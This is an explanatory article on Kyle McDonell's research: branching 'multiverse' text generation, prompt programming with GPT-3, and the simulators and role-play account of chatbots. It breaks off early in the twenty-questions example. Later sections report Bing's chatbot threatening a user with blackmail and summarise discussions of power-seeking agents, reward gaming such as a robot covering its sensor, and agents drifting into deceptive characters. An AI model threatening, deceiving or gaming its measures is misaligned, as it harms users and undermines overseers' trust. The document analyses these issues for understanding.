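# Kyle McDonell on prompt programming and language models as role-playing simulators

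## Kyle McDonell's work and the picture of text as a branching tree (2021)

Kyle McDonell researches large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. McDonell's best-known publications are two short 2021 papers about GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and "Role play with large language models", published in *Nature* in 2023. Laria Reynolds co-wrote all three, and Murray Shanahan co-wrote the last. The earliest paper is based on the observation that a language model can continue any given text in many ways, but a user normally sees only one. The later work builds on this observation.

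In *Multiversal views on language models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell gave their affiliation as knc.ai, in the United States. Later papers list McDonell's affiliation as EleutherAI, an open research group. It began in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public replica of GPT-3, according to the retrospective *EleutherAI* (2022), and most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. The affiliation is less informative than a university post would be, because EleutherAI coordinates its projects on a public Discord server and, by its own account, draws no strong line there between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions.

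McDonell has few other publications. In 2021 McDonell also co-wrote a paper on how to write prompts for GPT-3, a software framework for testing language models, and a post on the EleutherAI blog about factored cognition, the strategy of splitting a hard problem into easy ones. In the post, GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems step by step that it could not solve all at once. In 2022 McDonell was a co-author of BIG-bench, a very large collaborative set of tests for language models, and of *Researching Alignment Research*, an analysis of the literature on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). McDonell was also a co-author of *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which released an open language model. Its appendix on individual contributions credits McDonell, Reynolds, Leo Gao and Connor Leahy with the part on alignment. The two papers of 2021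 contain no such breakdown, so their ideas should be credited to both authors.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sometimes punctuation marks or blank spaces. The model that Black and colleagues built has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the same number as that of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Given a stretch of text, called the prompt or context, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written P(next token | context), and these probabilities add up to 1.

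The model itself does nothing more than this. To get a passage of text, a second and much simpler program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and feeds the longer context back to the model. The repetition of these steps is autoregressive sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The door opened and a" the model gives "man" a probability of 0.2, and that after "The door opened and a man" it gives "entered" 0.3. The chance of drawing both words is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probability of a longer passage is the same kind of product, where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_N are the tokens that follow it:

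P(y₁, …, y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since a list of questions is also a common kind of text. Companies turn base models into assistants through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes this behaviour. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that human raters prefer.

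OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a base model, and its fluency surprised people who had worked with earlier base models. Outsiders could use it only through a paid online service. OpenAI kept the training data private and did not confirm the sizes of the versions it offered. Black and colleagues assumed that these ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

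### One prompt, many continuations

Because each token comes from a random draw, two runs from the same prompt usually diverge. Reynolds and McDonell propose drawing several continuations, saving them all, and then using each one as a new prompt to be continued several times. This produces a tree with the original prompt at its root. The tree grows fast, since three continuations at each of five rounds make 243 endings. They call the structure below a prompt a multiverse. One of their examples starts from the words "In the beginning, GPT-3 created the root node of the".

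Others described text generation in the same way. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, an essay about a text-adventure game that runs on GPT models, points out that ordinary applications show the player a single branch and hide the alternatives, partly because generating text that nobody will read costs money.

Reynolds and McDonell add a comparison with physics. Quantum mechanics predicts the outcome of a measurement only as a set of probabilities. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe with its own version of the observer. They write that this is "the universe an autoregressive language model like GPT-3 can generate". They also borrow from David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, who imagined a virtual-reality machine that could render every physically possible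 environment. They see language models as a first approximation to that machine, though GPT-3 fell well short of it.

The many-worlds comparison fits the branching structure of GPT-3's possible texts but little else. In the many-worlds picture, every branch exists whether or not anyone observes it, while a branch of GPT-3's tree exists as text only after someone samples it. Quantum branches have amplitudes that can cancel one another out before the branches separate, whereas branches of text have ordinary probabilities and never affect each other. A writer can also splice two branches of text together from outside the tree, which no inhabitant of Everett's multiverse can do. The rest of the paper does not depend on the physics.

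A text can leave things open in two ways, and the difference matters for what follows. Suppose that halfway through a story the hero is in a dilemma and may or may not think of a way out. Reynolds and McDonell call this dynamic multiplicity, meaning that one present situation has several possible futures. The story also has a mysterious mentor, and nothing so far settles whether the mentor is good or evil. The words on the page therefore fit more than one underlying present situation, which is interpretational multiplicity. Any description in ordinary language has a great deal of it, since no description mentions every object in the room.

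They give no formula, but their definitions amount to a familiar sum:

P(future | text) = Σ P(present situation | text) × P(future | present situation, text)

The sum runs over all the situations that the text allows. In an invented example, the mentor is evil with probability 0.3. An evil mentor betrays the hero with probability 0.8, and a good one, under pressure, with probability 0.05. The probability of betrayal is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275, so a little over a quarter of the branches should contain it. In most of those branches the mentor was evil from the start, and in a few a good mentor gives in to pressure. The model outputs next-token probabilities rather than the 0.3 or the 0.8, and we can't tell from the branching tree alone whether anything inside the model corresponds to the separate terms of the sum.

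### Where the tree divides

The simplest way to grow a tree is to branch at fixed intervals, say every twenty tokens. Reynolds and McDonell point out that this wastes effort and produces some bad branches. At many points in a text, essentially only one next token makes sense, and the model often gives it a probability of more than 99 per cent. Forcing a second branch there means picking a token that doesn't make sense.

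Their alternative, adaptive branching, collects distinct tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, then starts a branch from each. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.9 and tokens are taken from most to least probable. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, it passes the threshold alone and the text continues in a single line. If the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the first three add up to 0.85 and the fourth brings the total to 0.95, so the text splits into four branches. The resulting tree shows, in their words, "stretches of relative determinism alternating with divergent junctures".

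They backed the description with a picture of one subtree, but a proper test takes far more sampling. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had the model write an answer to a question, then went back to each token of the answer, swapped in the alternatives with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They counted an abrupt change in the mix of final answers as a fork. On a question about an actress's name, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token, where the name Mia Sara appeared. From there the continuations converged on the wrong name.

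They found at least one such change in 63 per cent of the answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam, and in none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. The figure for story writing, the case nearest to Reynolds and McDonell's, was only 7 per cent. But the experiment recorded only which of two prescribed endings a story reached, so it could miss a complete change of plot along the way. This makes the low figure weaker evidence against the branching picture than it appears. A second measure also considers tokens the model could have drawn but didn't. It estimates the chance of getting through a whole text without drawing a token that would have sharply shifted the odds of the endings. For stories this was 0.27 on average, well inside the range for the other tasks (0.13 to 0.33).

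With 30 continuations per alternative, some apparent forks could be noise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, therefore used 200 per alternative on a set of 100 exam questions, and 1,000 on a couple of them, which removed most of the jitter. The odds of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed suddenly at a few tokens, which is close to what the 2021 paper describes. Both models were small, with 8 billion parameters, and neither was a base model. Fiction may also fork differently from multiple-choice reasoning.

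Adaptive branching looks only at the next token, whereas Bigelow and colleagues look at where the text ends up. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome in their 2024 experiments looked trivial, such as an opening parenthesis in an arithmetic problem. Conversely, a model may divide its probability evenly between "big" and "large" when the choice makes no difference to the story. An adaptive tree shows where the wording diverges, but a writer still has to read the branches to find out whether the plot changes.

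How wide is the tree? Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, answer with a single number, the branching factor. Let H be the entropy of the model's output, a standard measure of its total uncertainty, and N the number of tokens. The branching factor is

B = exp(H / N)

A regular tree with B equally likely options at each of N steps would have the same uncertainty as the model's actual, uneven tree. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues first discard the improbable tokens beyond a cumulative probability of 0.9, much as adaptive branching does. The invented five-token case above then scores about 3.5, because four options of unequal probability remain. The case with the 0.99 token scores 1.

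In Meta's openly available Llama models, they found that the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant cuts the branching factor by two to five times. At the beginning of an output, it could drop from 12 to 1.2. In another set of models, tested on story writing, the first stage of fine-tuning alone lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35. In both base models and assistants, the factor tends to fall as the text gets longer, but it rises sharply again if the experimenters replace the preceding text with random tokens.

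So the densely branching tree in the 2021 paper depicts a base model. The same tool attached to a typical assistant would draw a tree with fewer branches, though even a branching factor of just 1.2 per token gives about 80 million different texts over 100 tokens.

### The writing interface

Reynolds and McDonell wanted a branching rule because they were building a tool for writers. Over several months they had tried GPT-3 as an ordinary writing assistant, which adds text to the end of a document, and found that users wanted a better way to organise all the material it produced. Their prototype stores the continuations as nodes of a tree. One view shows the tree and lets the writer collapse subtrees or make any node the temporary root. Another shows a single node with everything leading up to it, as a continuous story. Writers can mark chapters, set bookmarks and keep notes outside the tree.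 For plots in which timelines converge, they can also give a node two parents or loop a branch back on itself, which sampling alone never does. The paper doesn't name the program, but socketteer has published the code for *loom*, a tree-based writing interface for GPT-3 with most of the same features.

GPT-3 could take only a limited amount of text as context, so the early chapters of a long story soon dropped out of the model's input. Surprisingly, users still found it easy to keep a long story coherent. Reynolds and McDonell explain this through interpretational multiplicity. The lost events are still among the pasts that fit the present page, so some continuations happen to agree with them. The writer keeps those continuations, so the coherence comes partly from the writer's choices.

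The evidence for the tool itself is thin. Five people tested it, and together with GPT-3 they wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories. Reynolds and McDonell judged the stories often astonishingly ingenious and beautiful, and three of the five testers reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before. But the test did not compare them with writers who used a plain text editor or the linear assistant, and no outside reader rated the stories. The test is enough to show that such a tool can work for somebody, but not that the tree made anyone write better.

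When a version of the interface made it easy to generate text but comparatively hard to edit it or rearrange the tree, users became passive. They relied almost entirely on GPT-3's output and chose among the branches as if playing a text adventure. This less flattering finding is the more informative one, since the developers had no motive to invent it. Reynolds and McDonell grant that using the tool this way can be fun, and efficient for exploring what might have happened. But they had wanted the writer and the model each to contribute, so they worked on easier editing, finer control over the context the model receives, and modes that encourage the writer to assemble one finished story from the branches.

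### Is a chess engine a multiverse generator too?

The chess program Stockfish also scores its options at every step. If you convert the scores into probabilities with a standard formula, sample moves, and keep all the games, you again get a tree that splits into finer and finer branches, and you could write nearly the same paper about it. According to this objection, the multiverse framing doesn't capture anything special about language models, and it seems profound only because people are so good at reading meaning into text.

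The objection is correct about the tree, since every process that chooses repeatedly among weighted options has one. The better reply is that the nodes of a text tree differ from those of a game tree in what they leave unstated. A chess position leaves nothing relevant unstated, so the chess tree has dynamic multiplicity but no interpretational multiplicity. Poker is a harder case because the opponent's cards are hidden, but the rules fix in advance what those cards can be. Two cards from a full pack make 1,326 possible hands, and a program can go through them one by one. Nobody could list all the possibilities for what the text leaves unstated about the mysterious mentor.

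Stockfish also differs from a base model in that it scores how good a move is, while a base model estimates how likely a piece of text is to come next in human writing. This is a weaker reply, because it would not apply to a chess network trained to predict human players' moves.

The objection that users read meaning into the text is harder to answer, and it applies directly to the evidence from the interface. The enthusiasm of five users is about what one would expect whether GPT-3's tree is a rich model of possible situations or a collection of fluent fragments in which practised readers find stories.

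Still, a writer can make many branches of this tree improbable at once by adding a sentence to the prompt, whereas a chess player can only make a move. For instance, if the writer adds that the mentor has served the enemy all along, every branch that needs an honest mentor becomes improbable. Reynolds and McDonell's other 2021 paper is about how to find words that have such an effect.

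## Prompt programming with GPT-3 (2021) and how its claims have held up

OpenAI presented GPT-3 as a model that could take on new tasks without fine-tuning. In a few-shot prompt, the user writes several solved examples followed by an unsolved case, and the model continues the pattern. A one-shot prompt contains one solved example, and a zero-shot prompt contains none, though it may describe the task in words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that scores usually rose with the number of examples. Many readers concluded, as the title suggests, that GPT-3 learns the task from the examples.

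Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, offered another explanation: GPT-3 has often already learned the task during its training on hundreds of gigabytes of text, and the examples mainly indicate which task the user wants and the form of the answer. They call this task location. If they are right, a clear prompt with no examples should do about as well as a few-shot prompt, and a low zero-shot score may only mean that the prompt was unclear.

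The disagreement with OpenAI is narrower than it looks, because Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that cover both learning a task from the prompt and recognizing one learned in training. They list the question among their paper's limitations and expected the answer to vary by task. They wrote that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", but thought GPT-3 probably learns to use a made-up word on the spot. When they defined the invented verb "screeg" in a prompt, GPT-3 produced a passable sentence in which people "screeghed at each other".

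### The translation experiment

For lack of time and money, Reynolds and McDonell tested their idea on a single task, translating French into English. They used Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and scored the translations with BLEU, a standard automatic measure. BLEU counts how many of the word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human one:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

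Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on, while b is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat sat on a mat". The four shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is about 54 out of 100. Changing one word in six lowers the score by nearly half, so even good translations score far below 100. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

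Reynolds and McDonell compared OpenAI's prompt format with two of their own. Their "simple colon" prompt consists of the word "French" and a colon, the French sentence, and then "English" and a colon on the next line. The "master translator" prompt presents the French phrase and continues: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They obtained these scores:

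| Prompt format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the simple colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten. On Babbage it scored lower than OpenAI's format, 23.5 to 25.1, though the master translator prompt scored higher. The simple colon prompt's own scores are better evidence for task location, since adding ten examples raised them by only 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage. A single example lowered the score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the example as the start of a story and carried its content over into the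 translation.

The comparison with OpenAI's format is less reliable, because Reynolds and McDonell's reproduction of that format scored well below OpenAI's published results. They suggest that OpenAI may have changed its service or used settings it didn't report. OpenAI published one-shot scores of 31.6 and 31.4 for its models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and 64-shot scores of 36.4 and 38.3. None of the new prompts reached the 64-shot scores. Reynolds and McDonell could not run 64 examples.

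They also had to guess the models' sizes, and assumed that Babbage had 6.7 billion parameters and Curie 13 billion. When EleutherAI ran the same models on other tests, their scores were close to those of the GPT-3 versions with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that both models were smaller than assumed. If they were, the case for task location would be slightly stronger, because Curie's zero-shot score of 33.3 would be about three points below the published 64-shot score for its size, instead of five.

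OpenAI's zero-shot prompt did poorly because GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation. Instead, it wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, as if leaving a blank for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that without these failures, zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be nearly equal. They did not count the failures, but if BLEU were a simple average over sentences and every failure scored zero, a failure rate of about 42 per cent would explain the whole gap between OpenAI's published scores of 22.4 and 38.3 for the larger model.

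Translation is also the easiest case for their thesis, since nobody thinks a model can learn French from ten sentences. They report that rewording the prompts helped on most of the tasks where OpenAI's zero-shot prompts had done worst, particularly question answering, but they give no figures.

### Do models learn from the examples?

Wrong answers in the examples should mislead a model that learns the task from them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by giving language models 16 examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, with the labels drawn at random. Scores dropped by at most about 5 points on nearly all models, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification. The models still did much better than with no examples. With two possible labels, half of the random ones are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried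 making every label wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 per cent of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

The models did use the layout of the examples, the set of possible labels and the kind of text. Min and colleagues concluded that this agrees with the 2021 paper on task location. They objected to the claim that examples are unnecessary, because they think examples are the easiest and least ambiguous way to convey a task. The objection is a little unfair, since Reynolds and McDonell recommend examples for some tasks, such as those that need an unusual format.

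Larger models, however, learn more from examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned them for every prompt, and removed any description of the task. A model could then succeed only by working out from the examples what each symbol stood for. Small models did poorly however many examples they got, but the largest GPT-3, with only 16 examples, scored as well as it did with the real labels. When the examples had random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as models grew. Reynolds and McDonell had therefore run their experiment on the smaller kind of model, which learns least from examples.

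Still, the largest GPT-3 learned little in this test. It could presumably already recognise a favourable review, and had only to learn that "0" now stood for one. Pan and colleagues concede that this may be an advanced form of recognition. Stronger evidence of learning comes from experiments in which models infer mathematical functions that were not in their training data. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, cites these experiments in distinguishing between choosing a familiar task and inferring an unfamiliar rule. Task location is a good account of how examples help with ordinary language tasks, but models can also use examples to infer new rules.

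Newer models seem to need examples even less for mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested fine-tuned open models, including the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on two sets of maths problems. Prompts with eight worked solutions generally did no better than a plain instruction to reason step by step. Replacing half the tokens in the solutions with "XXX" barely lowered the largest Qwen model's performance. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, benefited from the solutions, perhaps because their training had not included that kind of reasoning.

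Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that badly formatted prompts made GPT-3's zero-shot ability look worse than it was. Cheng and colleagues found that a scoring error also understated the zero-shot ability of newer models. Common evaluation programs took the last number in an output as the answer, but the zero-shot prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, so the programs often marked correct answers wrong. Examples in the prompt seemed to improve reasoning, but they had mainly taught the model to finish in the expected format.

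### Ruling out the wrong continuations

If the model already has a skill, the user needs to find words that elicit it, which Reynolds and McDonell call prompt programming. The simplest method is to name the task, as in "translate French to English", or to describe it, such as by asking for a paragraph that a second-grader could understand. The user can also give examples, though the model processes them as one continuous text and may not treat them as separate cases.

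A good prompt must also make unwanted continuations unlikely. A base model predicts how anyone might have continued the text, which Reynolds and McDonell describe as a superposition of authors. In their example, the instruction "Translate French to English:" is followed by a sentence beginning "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi", and the most likely failure is that the model writes another French sentence. Adding a line break after the French makes a translation more likely, and so does asking for a translation of "this French sentence". Quotation marks also help, although the passage might contain dialogue with its own quotation marks. The simple colon prompt is more reliable because it ends with "English:", after which almost nothing but a translation makes sense.

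Fine-tuning has made much of this craft unnecessary, since an assistant normally treats "translate this" as a request. But wording can still matter. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School found that small changes in prompting and evaluation could produce very different results from the same model.

### Reasoning before the answer

The most influential part of the 2021 paper concerns questions that need several steps. If the model has to answer in the next token, it must do all the computation in a single pass through its network. Reynolds and McDonell therefore proposed prompts that make the model write out intermediate steps, as a person would on scratch paper, so that it can use them as context for the text that follows. They warned against letting the model commit to an answer early, because it would then only rationalise that answer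 in the remaining text.

The user still has to get a definite answer once the reasoning is finished. Reynolds and McDonell did this by inserting the words "Thus, the correct answer is". To choose when, they had GPT-3 compute after every token how likely those words were to come next, and inserted them when the probability peaked.

Writing a separate prompt for each kind of problem takes a lot of work, so they also proposed metaprompts, general prompts that get the model to write the problem-specific part itself. One is "This problem asks us to", which leads the model to restate the problem. Another is "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They applied that sentence to an analogy question from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and GPT-3 wrote a four-step plan for answering it. A longer template took the model through the answer choices one at a time, which made it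 less likely to stray from the task.

In Reynolds and McDonell's worked mathematics example, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)) for f(x) = x*x. The correct answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. GPT-3 wrote 3*3*3 = 27. In the next line it correctly gave f(3) as 9, but then repeated 27. They do not mention the mistake, although it illustrates their warning about early answers.

Reynolds and McDonell reported no measurements of whether such sentences help. Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested this the following year in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). When they added "Let's think step by step" to questions for a fine-tuned successor of GPT-3, its accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. They extracted the answer with a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", much as Reynolds and McDonell had done.

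Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 sentences on the same problems. The one from the 2021 paper scored 72.2 per cent, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5. Kojima and colleagues wrote that Reynolds and McDonell had treated their sentence as specific to one task. This is inaccurate, because Reynolds and McDonell called it generic and used it on both the function problem and the SAT question. Kojima and colleagues were right that it had not been tested quantitatively.

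These results support the idea that the model had an untapped skill, but they don't show that examples are useless. Eight ordinary examples raised accuracy on MultiArith to only 33.8 per cent, far less than the single sentence did, but eight examples with the reasoning written out raised it to 93.0 per cent. The sentence did little for small models and slightly lowered accuracy on one test of common sense. Sometimes the model reached the right answer, kept going, and changed it to a wrong one.

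Developers have since trained models to reason in steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, notes that this fine-tuning is part of the reason smaller models can now do so. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 go further and write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, without any special sentence in the prompt. Users now mostly choose how much reasoning they want. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling such models to "think hard", because its authors got more consistent results that way than by leaving the amount to the model.

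By 2026 it had become difficult to stop models from reasoning in their answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the built-in reasoning of several current models and checked whether they still reasoned in the visible answer. On open-ended questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 99.9 per cent of responses. Averaged over five models, strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. One would expect that loss from Reynolds and McDonell's argument about scratch paper, although the sentence they used to prompt such reasoning is now largely unnecessary.

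More reasoning does not always help. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers tasks that involve the individual characters in a text. With four examples in the prompt, the model Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2 per cent with reasoning switched off and 88.6 per cent with it on. For Gemma4-31B, the setting made almost no difference on four of the tasks. *SyntaxBench* attributes Qwen's drop to the written reasoning itself, which varies in its surface form and distorts more than it helps on tasks a model can already do almost perfectly. The drop did not come from answers that the scoring program failed to read.

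Researchers have also pursued the broader hope behind metaprompts, that models would take over the writing of prompts. *Dual-Phase Accelerated Prompt Optimization* (2024) cites the 2021 paper alongside work on language models as "human-level prompt engineers". The citation doesn't establish that the idea came from Reynolds and McDonell, who themselves credit earlier researchers with generating prompts automatically.

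### Asking an expert

A prompt can also use a familiar person or situation from the model's training text. Reynolds and McDonell suggest putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, because the name evokes an outlook that would take paragraphs to describe. For a patient explanation that also corrects the user's mistakes, they recommend a dialogue between a teacher and a student. If the user just lists those requirements, GPT-3 may produce a comic scene in which it calls the user wrong every time, with growing exasperation.

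Their most elaborate metaprompt has the model choose whom to simulate. It is a short story that begins "I entered my question into the Expert Generator and waited." The machine in the story can simulate anyone, living or dead, real or fictional, and picks whoever is most qualified. In the printed example, the question is how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, and the machine picks Elon Musk. The text then describes Musk as a businessman and calls it surprising that the expert is not a philosopher or a computer scientist. A base model continues the story with a name that fits it, which may not be the name of the best-qualified person.

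The 2021 experiment does not show whether an expert role makes answers more accurate, because the master translator prompt changed the layout as well as adding an expert. It scored 3 points higher than the simple colon prompt on Babbage and 0.4 points lower on Curie. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested roles such as "a world-class physics expert" on difficult academic questions. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, and an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowered it. Roles with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered it.

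Many users still assign expert roles, and Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage them to. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the persona study, told the magazine that people expected personas to help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". Roles do change an answer's tone and emphasis, according to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*. Much of the 2021 advice therefore still holds, since Reynolds and McDonell recommended famous figures mainly for complex, open-ended tasks, where the point of view is part of what the user wants.

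Fine-tuning probably explains part of the change. A base model has been trained on bad translations as well as good ones, so a prompt that implies a good translator can make a good translation more likely. A modern assistant is trained to give competent answers by default, so telling it to act as an expert adds little, while telling it to act as a toddler moves it away from that default. Both results fit the idea of task location, since a role can keep a model from using knowledge it already has but can't give it more.

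## From simulated agents to role play (2022 to 2023)

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell compared GPT-3 to a "superposition of authors" rather than a single person because it could write as many different people, such as Gandhi answering a moral question. They advised users to think of the imagined writers as people with intentions and a style, but distinguished this from treating the model itself as human. Over the next two years, McDonell and co-authors extended the idea from authors to agents, and then to the characters that chatbots play.

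### Agents in a story

McDonell and Reynolds developed these ideas further in April 2022, in the alignment appendix they co-wrote for the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Much of the earlier theory of AI risk concerned expected utility maximisers, agents with one fixed goal that always choose the action they expect to serve it best. The appendix argues that language models don't fit this description, because the goals they pursue change with the prompt and contradict one another.

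A language model can still produce goal-directed behaviour. Given a story about a character pursuing a goal, it predicts what the character does next, and in this sense it simulates an agent. Black and colleagues call this "simulating agents at runtime". Such an agent does what characters like it typically do in the training text, which may not be what works best.

They saw a possible safety advantage in this. An agent that seeks the best possible action may seize power because power helps with almost any goal. It may also maximise a measure of success at the expense of the thing measured, like a cleaning robot that covers its own dust sensor. The appendix proposes testing whether simulated agents are less prone to these failures. It also warns that they may act on things the model has made up and may be less capable than agents trained by reinforcement learning. The appendix reports no experiments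 on these ideas.

In September 2022, a writer using the pseudonym janus posted an essay called *Simulators* on LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk. The essay distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and processes that appear in the text it generates. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam but aren't what the exam tests. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may show only that one prompt produced a character who got the question wrong. Reynolds and McDonell had made a similar point about low zero-shot scores.

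The essay also argues that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the model's own. Training adjusts a base model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in an existing text. The people in those texts want incompatible things and often pursue them badly. If a story is heading towards the villain's ruin, the model scores well by predicting the ruin, whatever the villain wants. This training also never scores the consequences of the model's own output, so a base model gets no reward for steering a text towards passages that are easy to predict or for avoiding being switched off.

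This argument is about what training rewards, so it does not prove that a base model has no goals. It also doesn't show that the simulacra are safe, since "any goal" includes harmful ones. And it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the output it generates.

### One character or many

Murray Shanahan, who worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, applied these ideas to chatbots with McDonell and Reynolds in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The preprint appeared in May 2023, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in November. The preprint cites *Simulators* for one of its two main metaphors and the 2021 multiverse paper for the branching tree.

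They discuss dialogue agents. A developer can build one from a base model by writing a program that alternates the user's text with the model's, and by putting a hidden dialogue prompt before the conversation. The prompt describes the agent, perhaps as a helpful assistant, and includes sample dialogue written as a script. The model continues the script, and the program removes cues such as "BOT:" before the user sees the reply.

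People naturally say that such an agent "knows" or "wants" something. Taken literally, these words exaggerate its resemblance to a human, but more technical language is clumsy and hard to follow. Shanahan and colleagues keep the everyday words but apply them to a character whose role the agent plays.

The role can change during a conversation. The dialogue prompt is short, and everything either side says afterwards adds to the description of the character or overrides it. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened one user with blackmail and professed its love to another. Novels and films are full of rejected lovers and AI systems that turn on people to protect themselves. When a conversation begins to resemble such a story, the model is likely to continue it by playing the corresponding character.

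A base model has no settled part to play, however, so the metaphor of a single role, which suggests an actor who has studied a part in advance, fits it imperfectly. Shanahan and colleagues add the metaphor from *Simulators*, in which the dialogue agent maintains a superposition of simulacra, all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, each with a probability. They compare this to improvised theatre. They recommend switching between the two metaphors, because a single character is easier to talk about and the superposition is more accurate.

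They give no formula for how the superposition changes, but the ordinary rule for updating probabilities illustrates it:

P(character | text and new line) ∝ P(character | text) × P(new line | character, text)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation so far fits a helpful character with probability 0.9 and a deceptive one with probability 0.1. The agent then produces a line that the helpful character would say with probability 0.1 and the deceptive one with probability 0.8. Multiplying the two probabilities for each character gives 0.09 and 0.08, and dividing each product by their sum gives about 0.53 for the helpful character and 0.47 for the deceptive one. A second such line would change these to about 0.12 and 0.88, so two lines could turn a mostly helpful agent into a mostly deceptive one.

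The rule also means that a line both characters are equally likely to say doesn't change the probabilities. If a deceptive character talks exactly like a helpful one for the first hour, that hour of good behaviour doesn't help rule out the deceptive character.

Shanahan and colleagues offer the superposition as a way of describing behaviour, and do not claim that anything inside the model corresponds to these characters or their probabilities. They define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling process and a suitable user interface, which is slightly wider than the definition in *Simulators*. The simulator is more powerful than any character, since it can produce all of them, but it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

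*Simulators* had already raised the difficulty that calling a model a role-player suggests there is somebody behind the role who wants to play it. Shanahan and colleagues keep the term but reject that implication, writing that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". On their account, a user who gets a polite chatbot to issue threats has shown only that the training text contains enough unpleasant people for the model to play one, and has not exposed the chatbot's true self.

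### Twenty questions

Their best illustration is the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In the chatbot version, a user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then starts guessing.

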